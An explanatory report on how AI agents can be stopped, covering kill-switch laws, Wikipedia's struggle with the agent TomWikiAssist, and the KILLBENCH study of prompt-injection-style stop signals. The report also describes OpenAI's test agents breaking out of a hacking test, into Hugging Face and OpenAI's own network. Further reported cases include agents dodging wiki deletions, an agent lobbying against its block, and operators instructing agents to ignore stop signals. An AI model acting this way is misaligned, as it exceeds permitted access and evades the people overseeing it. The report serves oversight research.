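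A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and an unanswered request would count as refused. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Perez objects that an order would have no expiry date and no conditions for restarting, and that it could not be addressed to firms that supply only the computing.

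A company that defies an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. If the system brings in more than $7.3 billion a year, the company's daily revenue from it would exceed the fine, but the government could also go to court to enforce the order.

According to PolicyRisk, the bill had eleven cosponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and the House had not voted on it. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a bill from Representative Tom Kean among recent proposals to require AI kill switches.

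In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model, its training and every copy under their control. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that his executive order of September 2026 revived parts of that bill. The order asked for recommendations by 16 November but did not require a kill switch. The recommendations, released on 18 November, include letting state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026). The recommendations alone do not give any official that power.

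### What an ordinary person can demand

None of these laws or bills gives an ordinary person the right to stop an agent. A Korean user may have to activate an emergency shutdown on an agency's orders, but can't make the agency order one. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, users would receive notice of a stop where practicable, and only the company could ask for a review. The bill would also exempt the company's confidential submissions from public records requests, so outsiders would have trouble judging whether the Secretary had acted too late or without cause.

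The EU comes closest to giving people a right to have an authority consider a stop. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, a person can complain to a national authority about a breach of the Act, and the authority must take the complaint into account. It doesn't have to investigate that case, reply by a deadline or give reasons for leaving the system running. The complaint must concern a breach, not harm alone. Until December 2027 at the earliest, it can't be based on the duties to provide a stop button and suspend use, because those duties have been postponed.

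Other rights let people challenge a decision about themselves. From January 2027, Coloradans who suffer an adverse outcome from an automated decision can request a human review, where commercially reasonable. This suits someone refused a loan, but the system keeps deciding everyone else's applications during the review. Perez concludes that AI laws leave out bystanders as a source of knowledge, because they rely almost entirely on what the regulated company reports.

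Outsiders with no legal right to stop a system can still have influence. Amazon had no authority to stop Fable 5, but senior officials took its calls, and the model was offline about a day later. Officials are unlikely to do the same for someone in Shambaugh's position, with a complaint about one agent and one blog post.

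## Stopping an agent that offers outsiders no button

Most people harmed by an agent have no stop button and no official who will respond to them, but they can still try three things. Whoever runs a website can block the agent's account or internet address. Anyone can complain to the agent's operator, or to a company the agent depends on, such as its web host or the supplier of its language model. And anyone who can write where the agent reads can leave text meant to make it stop.

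A site can block an agent without the agent's cooperation, but the block protects only that site, and the agent may get around it with a new account or address. An agent can also connect through residential proxies, which route its traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. Blocking those addresses may lock out the households without stopping the agent.

Deleting an agent's work is less effective than blocking the agent. In June 2026 the moderator of a German wiki began deleting pages that OpenAI's agents had made, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. One agent noted that the deletions seemed to run in alphabetical order and gave the name of a replacement page beginning with "ZZZ", according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The moderator would have had trouble complaining to the operator, since OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported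 it (Fortune, 2026).

An outsider can use a text signal without controlling the site or getting a reply from the operator. The signal exploits the same weakness as prompt injection, which is that a language model can't reliably separate the instructions it should follow from other text it reads. Wikipedia editors tried such a signal in March 2026.

### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

In the first week of March, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting and created several new ones. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account soon replied that it was an AI agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and run through OpenClaw, and it added a notice saying so to its user page. Its operator was the chief technology officer of a company called Covexent, according to IBTimes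 UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026).

According to The Wikipedian, an editor then posted a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent fell silent. Another editor blocked the account and, less than a week later, asked on its talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length a day later, naming the person it said was its operator.

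An editor posted the signal again, and this time it had no effect. The agent wrote a complaint accusing an editor of incivility and harassment, and called the signal targeted interference with its part in the discussion. The block kept the agent from filing the complaint on the administrators' noticeboard, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file it. Wikipedia then withdrew the agent's access to the talk page too.

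| What editors did | What happened | Did it depend on the agent's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the writing as AI-generated | The account disclosed that it was an agent | Yes |
| Posted the text signal | The agent fell silent | Yes, and on the operator leaving the code alone |
| Blocked the account | It could edit only its own talk page | No |
| Asked what the agent was for | It answered and named an operator | Yes |
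| Posted the signal again | It carried on and wrote a complaint | Yes, and the signal failed |
| Withdrew talk-page access | It could no longer write there | No |

The editor named in the complaint searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two signals, which would explain why the second one failed. The change also suggests that the operator believed the first signal had worked. The agent's silence alone is weak evidence that the signal worked, because the block came soon after it and the agent may have had nothing more to post.

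Neither the signal nor the block ended the agent's run. Wikipedia's editors had protected the site but had no power to do more, and the agent went on to publish blog posts about what had happened and discuss it on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. In one post it wrote that it could no longer reply on the talk page, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

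Editors were also lucky that the agent identified itself when challenged. On 19 March, they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had used residential proxies and ignored warnings while editing various articles. The account stopped editing and an administrator blocked it. If its operator had opened another account and told the agent to write in a less recognisable style, editors would have had to detect it again.

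### How Wikipedia's rules changed

When TomWikiAssist appeared, Wikipedia's guideline on language models only prohibited using them to write new articles from scratch. Editors had been debating since mid-February whether the older rule against "bot-like editing" also covered AI agents. That rule was written to address fast, high-volume editing, but TomWikiAssist had edited at the pace of a person.

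Later in March, Wikipedia editors adopted a stricter guideline that bans using language models to generate or rewrite article content. According to Gizmodo, it exempts copyediting one's own text and help with translations. The editor who proposed the change told Reporters' Lab that it was a response to agents as well as people, since an agent can cause disruption around the clock (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

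In June, co-founder Jimmy Wales said that Wikipedia did not trust AI enough to let it edit articles directly (Kitson, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*, 2026). The ban was still in force in October, though some AI-written text was getting past it, according to IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

The ban makes a stop easier to justify, because an editor now has to show only that a language model wrote the text, not that an agent's articles are bad or that it edits too fast. Authorship can be hard to prove, though, and a mistake means blocking a person whose prose reads like a machine's. The editors discussing TomWikiAssist had a similar problem, because some suspected a human hoax. One of them replied that it made no difference, because they would treat a person posing as an agent the same way.

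The guideline gives administrators firmer grounds for blocking an agent, which they already had the technical means to do. It doesn't require agents to have a shutoff page or respond to any signal.

### How often text signals work

Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested text signals more systematically in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, using a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 prompts asking for harmful work in eight areas, such as harassment, collecting personal data and probing websites for security flaws. The prompts used known tricks for getting past a model's refusals. They then placed a stop signal in the second web page each agent opened and recorded whether the agent halted. They also gave agents 250 legitimate tasks to see whether the signals would stop those too.

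The agents came in four configurations. The default agent read web pages as text, and a multimodal one could also see them as images. In the third, the operator gave the agent standing instructions to ignore any stop signal in a page. The fourth used an open model with its safety training removed.

Some agents refused the harmful task before they reached the signal, and counting those refusals would flatter the signal. The main measure therefore leaves them out:

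halt rate = runs halted at the signal ÷ runs that had not already refused

If 60 of 100 agents refuse unprompted and 30 of the other 40 halt when they read the signal, the halt rate is 75%, because it counts only those 40. The agent must halt as soon as it reads the signal, before it does anything harmful.

| Signal | How it works | Average halt rate | Legitimate tasks completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|---|
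| None | | | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | Hidden text, found by automated search, that leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Planted command | A handwritten order to halt, in the style of a prompt injection | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | A warning that cites computer-misuse and other laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | Characters tuned on a different model to provoke a refusal | 3.7% | 48.4% |

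The averages conceal wide differences between models:

| Model | Refused with no signal present | Halt rate, averaged over the four signals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.2% | 46.2% |
| Grok-4.3 | 7.3% | about 43% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.5% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5 without safety training | 0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma4 | 0.5% | 8.9% |

The figure for Grok-4.3 is calculated from the study's other averages. The optimised string hardly ever worked, which lowers every model's average. The best result was far higher, at 98% for AutoGuard on the multimodal agent using Grok-4.3. A bystander who knew which model an agent used could pick a suitable signal, but outsiders rarely know which model it is.

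The legal notice depends on safety training more than the other methods do. The notice halted 73% of default agents using GPT-5.2, but only 0.2% of those using the model with its safety training removed. The planted command and AutoGuard still halted agents using that model in more than a third of runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that whoever removed the training targeted the model's responses to its user and left its responses to web content largely alone.

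An operator can do much more to defeat a signal. When agents had standing instructions to ignore stop signals, the planted command's average halt rate fell from 63% to 8%, and AutoGuard's fell from 57% to 16%. TomWikiAssist's operator may have made a change with a similar effect. Text signals therefore work best against agents whose operators haven't thought about them, and they will probably work less often as operators learn of them.

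### Why real halt rates would be lower

A signal can fail because the agent never reads it or because the agent reads it and continues:

chance of a halt = chance the agent reads the signal × chance it halts after reading it

KILLBENCH measures only the second factor. Every agent that hadn't already refused saw the signal, because the researchers put it on a page the agent was certain to open and used software that always passed the text to the model. On the open web, an agent may never visit that page, cut the text to save space, or work from a screenshot in which hidden text doesn't appear. If half of the agents read the signal, AutoGuard's 47% would fall to under 24%. The published rates are in this sense an upper bound for the signals and models tested.

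The study also ran each combination of agent, signal and model only once, and it counted halts rather than harm prevented. OpenAI has released newer models than GPT-5.2, and they may respond differently.

### Stopping the wrong agents

Every signal tested also disrupted legitimate agents. The planted command halted harmful agents about as often as AutoGuard did, but it left GPT-5.2 able to finish fewer than one in a hundred legitimate tasks. The optimised string disrupted legitimate work the least, but only because it had little effect on either kind of agent. AutoGuard disrupted less legitimate work than expected given how often it halted harmful agents, perhaps because it prompts the model to judge its task instead of ordering it to stop. Even so, it prevented GPT-5.2 from completing almost three quarters of the legitimate tasks it would otherwise have finished.

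How much this matters depends on what share of the visiting agents are harmful. Suppose 1,000 agents using GPT-5.2 visit a shop's website, and ten of them are harmful. AutoGuard halted about half of this model's harmful runs, so it would stop about five of the ten. Of the other 990 agents, about 779 would finish their tasks without the signal, but only about 218 would finish with it. The shop would lose about 561 legitimate tasks to stop five harmful agents, or about 112 for each agent stopped.

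A signal on TomWikiAssist's talk page could stop every agent that read it and still do little collateral damage, because hardly any other agent had reason to read that page. Lee and colleagues suggest that site owners put signals only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and payment forms. That would stop fewer useful agents, though an agent paying a bill for its owner still has to open the payment form. Anyone able to post on a page could also use the same text to shut off useful agents on purpose.

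### The intrusion at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face did not depend on the agents' cooperation. The agents were taking a hacking test and looking for material that would help them pass. Their operator had missed earlier chances to stop them.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff investigate odd activity in the test and advise that it need not stop |
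| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
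| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

These dates come from OpenAI's technical report. Fortune (2026), using Hugging Face's timeline, reports that the attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company stopped the intrusion. Software that used a language model to sort security alerts connected several warning signs. Staff then closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, removed its access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They did not need to know who ran the agents or which model the agents used, and the company still knew neither on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems when OpenAI's staff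 contacted it about their investigation.

Few bystanders could have done the same. Hugging Face had security staff, full control of the systems under attack and enough computing power to run its own AI model. It needed that model to analyze more than 17,000 logged events, because the safeguards on commercial models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and had blocked the attack commands in the logs.

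Accounts differ on how long it took to identify the agents. Perez counts four days, which matches the time from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July to the discovery on 20 July. It took seven days counting from the end of the intrusion, and the public learned of the discovery a day after it was made.

The delay mattered because Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access only to its own systems. On 19 July, agents in other test runs gained control of machines inside OpenAI's research network. OpenAI halted the tests after an alert that day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. A warning traceable to OpenAI on 13 July might have prompted these steps about a week sooner.

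The two companies were in contact on 17 July but did not realise they were dealing with the same agents. They realised this three days later, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

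### Helping outsiders find the operator

Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, had similar trouble tracing agents. After reading reports of rogue agents elsewhere, its staff searched their records and found that OpenAI's agents had changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to fetch data from other sites through it. The agents had also sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia announced these findings on 5 October, according to *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026). The foundation complained of the effort needed to trace the activity and asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy for site owners to identify.

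In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Someone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up information about it, including whom to contact to shut it down. Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), includes identifiers in a larger set of proposed shared systems, along with channels for reporting incidents and ways to reverse an agent's actions.

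Wikipedia's approved bots already work roughly like this, since each has its own account and a named operator who must answer messages. With the same information about the agent that attacked him, Shambaugh could have contacted its operator.

One objection to identifiers is that the most dangerous agents won't carry them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials and sent traffic through third-party services, so a label on OpenAI's ordinary traffic might have been lost before it reached Hugging Face. But the server name in Hugging Face's evidence suggests that a partial trace can be enough if someone can look up an emergency contact for it. Identifiers would also help with the many agents whose operators mean no harm and would want to know about a fault.

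Sites could pressure the rest by refusing agents that don't identify themselves. They would have to distinguish unlabelled agents from people, and some agents already present themselves as ordinary browsers. Stricter checks would catch more agents but also inconvenience more people.

Identifiers also raise a privacy problem. TomWikiAssist named its supposed operator without being asked, and editors couldn't tell whether the name was right. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' identities, and if the agent had made the name up, a stranger could have received the complaints. A cryptographic signature would make an identifier hard to forge. The identifier also needn't reveal the operator's name, because a registry could forward complaints, much as the authorities can trace a car's owner from its number plate without telling passers-by who it is.

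A contact point also achieves little if the operator doesn't want to stop the agent. TomWikiAssist's operator appears to have responded to the first signal by changing the code. In such a case, it would be more effective to complain to the company that supplies the model, which can cut the agent off without the operator's consent. Anthropic could not have identified the customer from a Wikipedia username, but it could have done so from an identifier attached to the agent's run.

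No supplier can remotely switch off a model that the operator has downloaded and runs on their own computer. KILLBENCH includes a model without safety training that anyone can run this way. The bystander can then turn only to the operator, the companies that provide the agent's internet connection and accounts, and the affected sites, which may be able to block the agent.

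## Do people press the button in time?

A stop button that bystanders can press helps only if one of them presses it before most of the harm has happened. A wiki's shutoff page doesn't protect articles that a bot damages before anyone notices, and Knight Capital's staff generally didn't read the 97 emails that named the faulty router. Direct evidence about bystanders and AI agents is scarce. The closest evidence comes from escalator accidents, a study of 1,400 AI incidents, the behaviour of pilots and industrial workers with clear authority to stop, and people who interrupt their own coding agents.

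### Two accidents on one escalator

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His clothing caught in the machinery and his shirt tightened around his throat. About 12 people walked past before one called for help, roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Perez notes that they were using the adjacent stairs, and that two of them pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on. Nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

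In a statement in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority, the MBTA, responded that anyone can stop an escalator in an emergency by pressing the red button at the top or bottom. It also ran a campaign to remind riders of this. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. According to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the rider ahead of her pressed the button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes.

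Two accidents can't establish that the campaign made the difference. If riders pressed the button in half of all such accidents, with or without a campaign, a missed stop followed by a successful one would still happen one time in four. The circumstances also differed. The rider in July was just ahead of the woman when she fell, while many of the people on the staircase in February came across a man who was already lying there before dawn, and some may have thought he was drunk or asleep. Riders may also have learned about the button from news coverage of McCluskey's death.

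Riders had pressed such buttons before the campaign. When an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station injured several people in September 2021, a passenger found and hit the red button, CBS News reported. In June 2026 passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by loose clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). These cases don't show how often people press the button in time either, because accidents that someone stops quickly are less likely to make the news.

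One failure does show, though, that people may not press a stop button even when the hazard is visible, the button is marked and anyone is allowed to press it. Indifference only partly explains this, since two people did try to help. Perez cites a study of security-camera footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two who pulled at McCluskey may not have known about the button, or may not have thought of it in the moment.

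Staff on the spot can be quicker. After two people fell on the same Washington escalator in May 2026, inspectors reviewed the video for WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave (B04) Escalator Inspection* (2026). The station manager had shut the escalators down about 57 seconds after the first fall, and a security guard at the bottom had stopped the escalator about a minute after the second. But the manager on duty during the inspection pointed out that the live video is available only inside the station booth. Staff who leave the booth can't see most of the station. Similarly, an agent's operator who steps away from the monitoring screen may miss a fault.

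A person trapped in an escalator is more obviously an emergency than a wrong bill or a hostile blog post. But stopping the escalator was harder in one respect, because McCluskey couldn't reach the button himself, whereas the person an agent harms often could if the operator provided one.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's study is the broadest evidence on whether anyone stops AI systems that are doing harm. It uses the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of 1,480 reported harms and near harms going back to 2003. Perez used 80 incidents to develop rules for classifying them, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400. Both models read the same summary and up to eight reports for each incident, and neither saw the other's answers.

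The models first judged whether the AI system was central to the harm. This removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez decided in advance how to resolve disagreements. He judged some cases himself, settled others by written rules, and resolved the rest against his argument that harmful AI too often goes unstopped.

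| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of 1,213 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 | 80.1% |
| A company or other private institution withdrew it | 76 | 6.3% |
| A government body ordered a stop | 58 | 4.8% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3.4% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 2.8% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 2.6% |

Built-in cutoffs, the closest category in the table to a kill switch, made 32 of the 241 stops, or 13%. An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm or the deployment. Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, counts, but a shopping mall's decision that year to dock its security robots does not, because the robot that had run into a small child had already gone back on patrol. The counts measure only whether a stop came, so a stop after a day counts the same as one after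 a second.

Perez found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents where none was made. In 340 of them, a stop was available and nobody used it. He judged that 506 of the other 632 lacked a legal authority to make or compel the stop and 126 lacked the technology.

The 340 incidents in which nobody used an available stop are the closest parallel to the riders at Davis station. Somebody did use one in another 238, or 41% of the 578 incidents where a stop was available. But "available" means that some actor, such as the developer, a regulator or a court, could have pressed a switch or invoked a legal power. The 41% is therefore more a measure of institutions with authority than of bystanders.

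The 340 is also one of the study's shakier numbers. The two models agreed on 91% of incidents about whether AI was central, on 80% about what stopped the system, and on only 60% about feasibility. Part of that agreement is luck, which a measure called Cohen's kappa removes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. The second value looks low given 80% agreement because most incidents had no stop, so two coders guessing only from how common each answer was would agree about 63% of the time.

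The models disagreed most over whether a stop was available or merely possible. If a company could have switched its system off but had no duty to, either answer is defensible. The models split this way on 273 of the 972 incidents, and where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available but unused. The true number of unused stops may therefore be well below 340. In the extreme case, if all 273 were counted this way and should not have been, only 67 would remain. The models may also be wrong where they agree. Perez rechecked 24 such incidents, chosen from the harder cases, and changed the coding of five.

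The finding that nothing stopped about 80% of the systems is more reliable as a description of the database. The share rises to about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way, and it is 82.6% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

The figure is much weaker as an estimate for AI systems in general, because a quick stop often keeps an incident out of the database. In an invented example, 1,000 systems go wrong and people stop 800 in time. If reporters hear about 5% of the stopped systems and 50% of the rest, the database receives 40 stopped cases and 100 unstopped ones. It would show that 71% went unstopped, when the true figure was 20%. The database does accept near harms, which should offset some of this, but it doesn't label them, so nobody can tell how much.

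Perez also found that stops were more common for more autonomous systems. They occurred in 18% of incidents with ordinary tools, 23% with systems that assist a human decision and 32% with agentic ones. This result depends on the least reliable of the codes, and the 120 agentic incidents include self-driving cars and patrol robots. In 35 of the 120, a stop was possible but absent. In 30 of those, the missing element was technical, so there was no button to press. Only six of the 30 involved software agents.

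### Trained people with authority to stop

Airline pilots have the training and clear authority to abandon a landing, but they rarely do so when they should. This suggests that not knowing the button and doubting their right to use it are not the only reasons bystanders fail to press. An approach is unstable when the aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or otherwise outside set limits, and pilots are then supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. They do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis that Perez cites.

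These pilots know the rule, have practised the manoeuvre and can read their speed and height from the instruments. But they may have no reason to believe that this particular approach will end badly, since nearly all unstable approaches end in a safe landing. Suppose one in 10,000 causes an accident, and an accident is a million times as bad as a go-around. By the earlier inequality, going around is right whenever the chance of an accident exceeds about one in a million, so the rule is sound. Yet a pilot who ignores it will have, on average, 9,999 uneventful landings for every accident, and could fly for a whole career without seeing why the rule exists. Every go-around, however, uses fuel and time, and the crew has to explain the delay.

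Airlines have responded with automated warnings that are difficult to ignore. A person supervising a software agent is in much the same position as the pilot, because the job is nearly finished and the last hundred steps that looked odd turned out fine. Unlike a pilot, who has to decide within seconds while flying the aircraft, the supervisor can often pause the agent and think.

Car factories make it easier to raise the alarm. In the system that Toyota made famous, a worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line halts only if the two of them can't fix the defect before the car reaches a set point. Because most pulls need not stop production, workers can pull the cord on a suspicion. An AI agent's operator could copy this by letting a customer's press hold back the agent's irreversible actions for ten minutes while staff investigated. If nobody answered in that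 time, the agent would halt.

Industrial laws differ on who may stop dangerous work. Perez explains that under US federal rules, "qualified operators" carry out an emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and other employees have only a right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. Their refusal doesn't shut down the plant. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one. The offshore drilling rules go further and let everyone on the platform order dangerous work to stop.

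Stopping takes longer under California's version, because someone first has to find and persuade the operator, but it suits a plant where an abrupt halt can itself cause a release. The existence of these rights doesn't show that people use them, and the pilots' record is a reason not to assume they do.

### How often users interrupt a running agent

People who use coding agents press stop far more often than pilots go around. In each turn of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user gives an instruction and the agent works until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with about ten sessions behind them interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. If turns are independent, a user who interrupts at the 5% rate has a 64% chance of interrupting at least once in 20 turns, and one who interrupts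 at the 9% rate has an 85% chance.

Experienced users also check less beforehand. The share of sessions in which the agent ran with no manual approvals rose from roughly 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as people watching for trouble instead of reviewing each step. The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Four extra interruptions per hundred turns can be called a near doubling or a small change, but it is unclear whether they make up for the approvals that users have given up.

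The available figures don't include how many turns needed a stop. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have needed to intervene less, watched less closely, or both. Many interruptions are also unrelated to harm, since people interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds.

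*SWE-chat* (2026), an outside study of real Claude Code sessions, found somewhat lower rates. Users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with the agent, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude paused to ask more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks. The studies drew on different users, which may explain the difference, but Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its model asks when it should.

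*SWE-chat* found that users corrected the agent after it had finished on roughly 46% of their prompts, about ten times as often as they interrupted it. A late correction is usually good enough for code, because a programmer can restore the earlier version, but it is too late for an email that the agent has already sent. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, but objecting afterwards helps least with those actions.

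People often have little time to object sooner. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds, so the Washington station manager's 57-second response, though quick for an escalator, would have come too late for more than half of turns. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

Asking users to approve each action first would remove the need to stop the agent in time, but people tire of approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and the company suspects that many do so without thinking. That post explains why several Anthropic plans would no longer ask by default, so the company had reason to stress the weakness of manual review.

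The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users were inattentive. If 97% of the requests were harmless, a user who judged every request correctly would approve 97% of them. A user who rejected 3% at random would have the same approval rate but let through about 97% of the dangerous requests. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to plant dangerous requests and count how many were refused.

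Interviews suggest that at least some users are careless. One software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". Another felt that following the agent too closely turned a user of AI into its maintainer. How closely the interviewees watched the agent depended on the risk, the difficulty of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had.

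All these people are operators. They sit in front of the agent, know what they asked it to do, have the stop control within reach and face no penalty for interrupting needlessly. Their interruption rates show that people will use a stop control under those conditions, but can't be used to predict how often a stranger who meets the agent once would do so.

### What makes a press more likely

Seeing the harm happen seems to matter most. In July the rider who pressed the button was there when the woman fell. The people who receive an agent's output are also placed to see harm as it happens, which is the best argument for giving them a stop button. They may still not recognise an error as an emergency, so an agent's messages should state what the agent is supposed to be doing, as a good shutoff page does.

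People also have to think of the button at the right moment. The Boston evidence that publicity helps is suggestive at best, but publicity is cheap. Cambridge asks riders to note where the buttons are before they step on the escalator, but few people will study an agent's stop procedure in advance. A software operator can do better than a poster by putting the control where the harm appears, such as on the bill itself.

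Fear of blame probably discourages people from pressing, though the evidence is mostly indirect. By the earlier calculation, pressing can be right even when nine presses in ten prove unnecessary. Someone blamed for every unnecessary press would be blamed nine times for each useful one, and would sensibly wait until the danger was almost certain. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that the MBTA publicly praised the rider who stopped the escalator in July, and the offshore rules forbid reprisals. Neither example shows how much praise or protection affects people's willingness to press.

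Practice makes people faster once they have decided to act. An off-duty apprentice at New York's transit agency, the MTA, saw an elderly passenger fall on an escalator and stopped it at once, according to the agency's commendation. This is a single case, and commendations only record people who acted. Experienced Claude Code users also interrupt it more than beginners do. But pilots practise go-arounds too, so practice evidently doesn't overcome a strong wish to finish what one has started.

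People doing the work want to finish it, which is a reason not to give the button only to them. A pilot wants to land and a hurried developer wants to deliver, but a stranger who receives a wrong bill has no stake in the billing run. Bystanders may take longer than the operator to understand a fault but may be more willing to stop it. Markets are an exception, because almost everyone there stands to gain or lose money from a halt.

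If nobody can be relied on to press the button, an agent can be made to stop by default. Perez describes proposals for computer chips that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. A small agent could have a simpler version, a timer that pauses it every few hours until its operator confirms that it should continue. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh left it running for six days after the post. A timer would at least have required the operator to check on it, though a person who approves 97% of prompts might well have confirmed without reading.

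## How often stops are misused, and what prevents it

Bystanders will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong, either by mistake or as a prank or to gain something. Nobody appears to have published counts of either mistaken or deliberate misuse for software agents. The closest figures come from fire alarms and train passenger alarms, which anyone can also set off.

### False alarms on trains

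In 2018 passengers on Greater Anglia, a train company in the east of England, set off the emergency alarm without reason 219 times, according to the Gazette (2019), a local newspaper. The alarms delayed trains by about 4,100 minutes in total, or 19 minutes each. Some passengers had slept past their station, others wanted to get off, and one forced the doors open and climbed down onto the track. *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* (Holden, 2019) describes all 219 activations as malicious. Most probably count as misuse as defined here, since someone who stops a train to get off acts deliberately and for gain.

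Passengers made 84.9 million journeys with the company in 2018–19, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Measuring Up* (2019), so there was about one misused alarm for every 388,000 journeys. The company's delays from all causes totalled about 789,000 minutes in the year to March 2019, based on the regulator's *TOC Key Statistics (April 2021 to March 2022)* (2022), and misused alarms caused roughly 0.5% of them. The alarm count covers a calendar year and the other figures mostly don't, but that hardly affects rates this low.

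The rate per train is much higher, because every train carries many people who could pull the alarm. Greater Anglia planned 442,402 trains in 2025–26, according to *TOC key statistics (April 2025 to March 2026)* (2026). If it ran about as many in 2018, misuse stopped one train in 2,000. The rate of misuse per agent likewise rises with the number of people who can press its stop button, as in the earlier example of a team that doubled in size.

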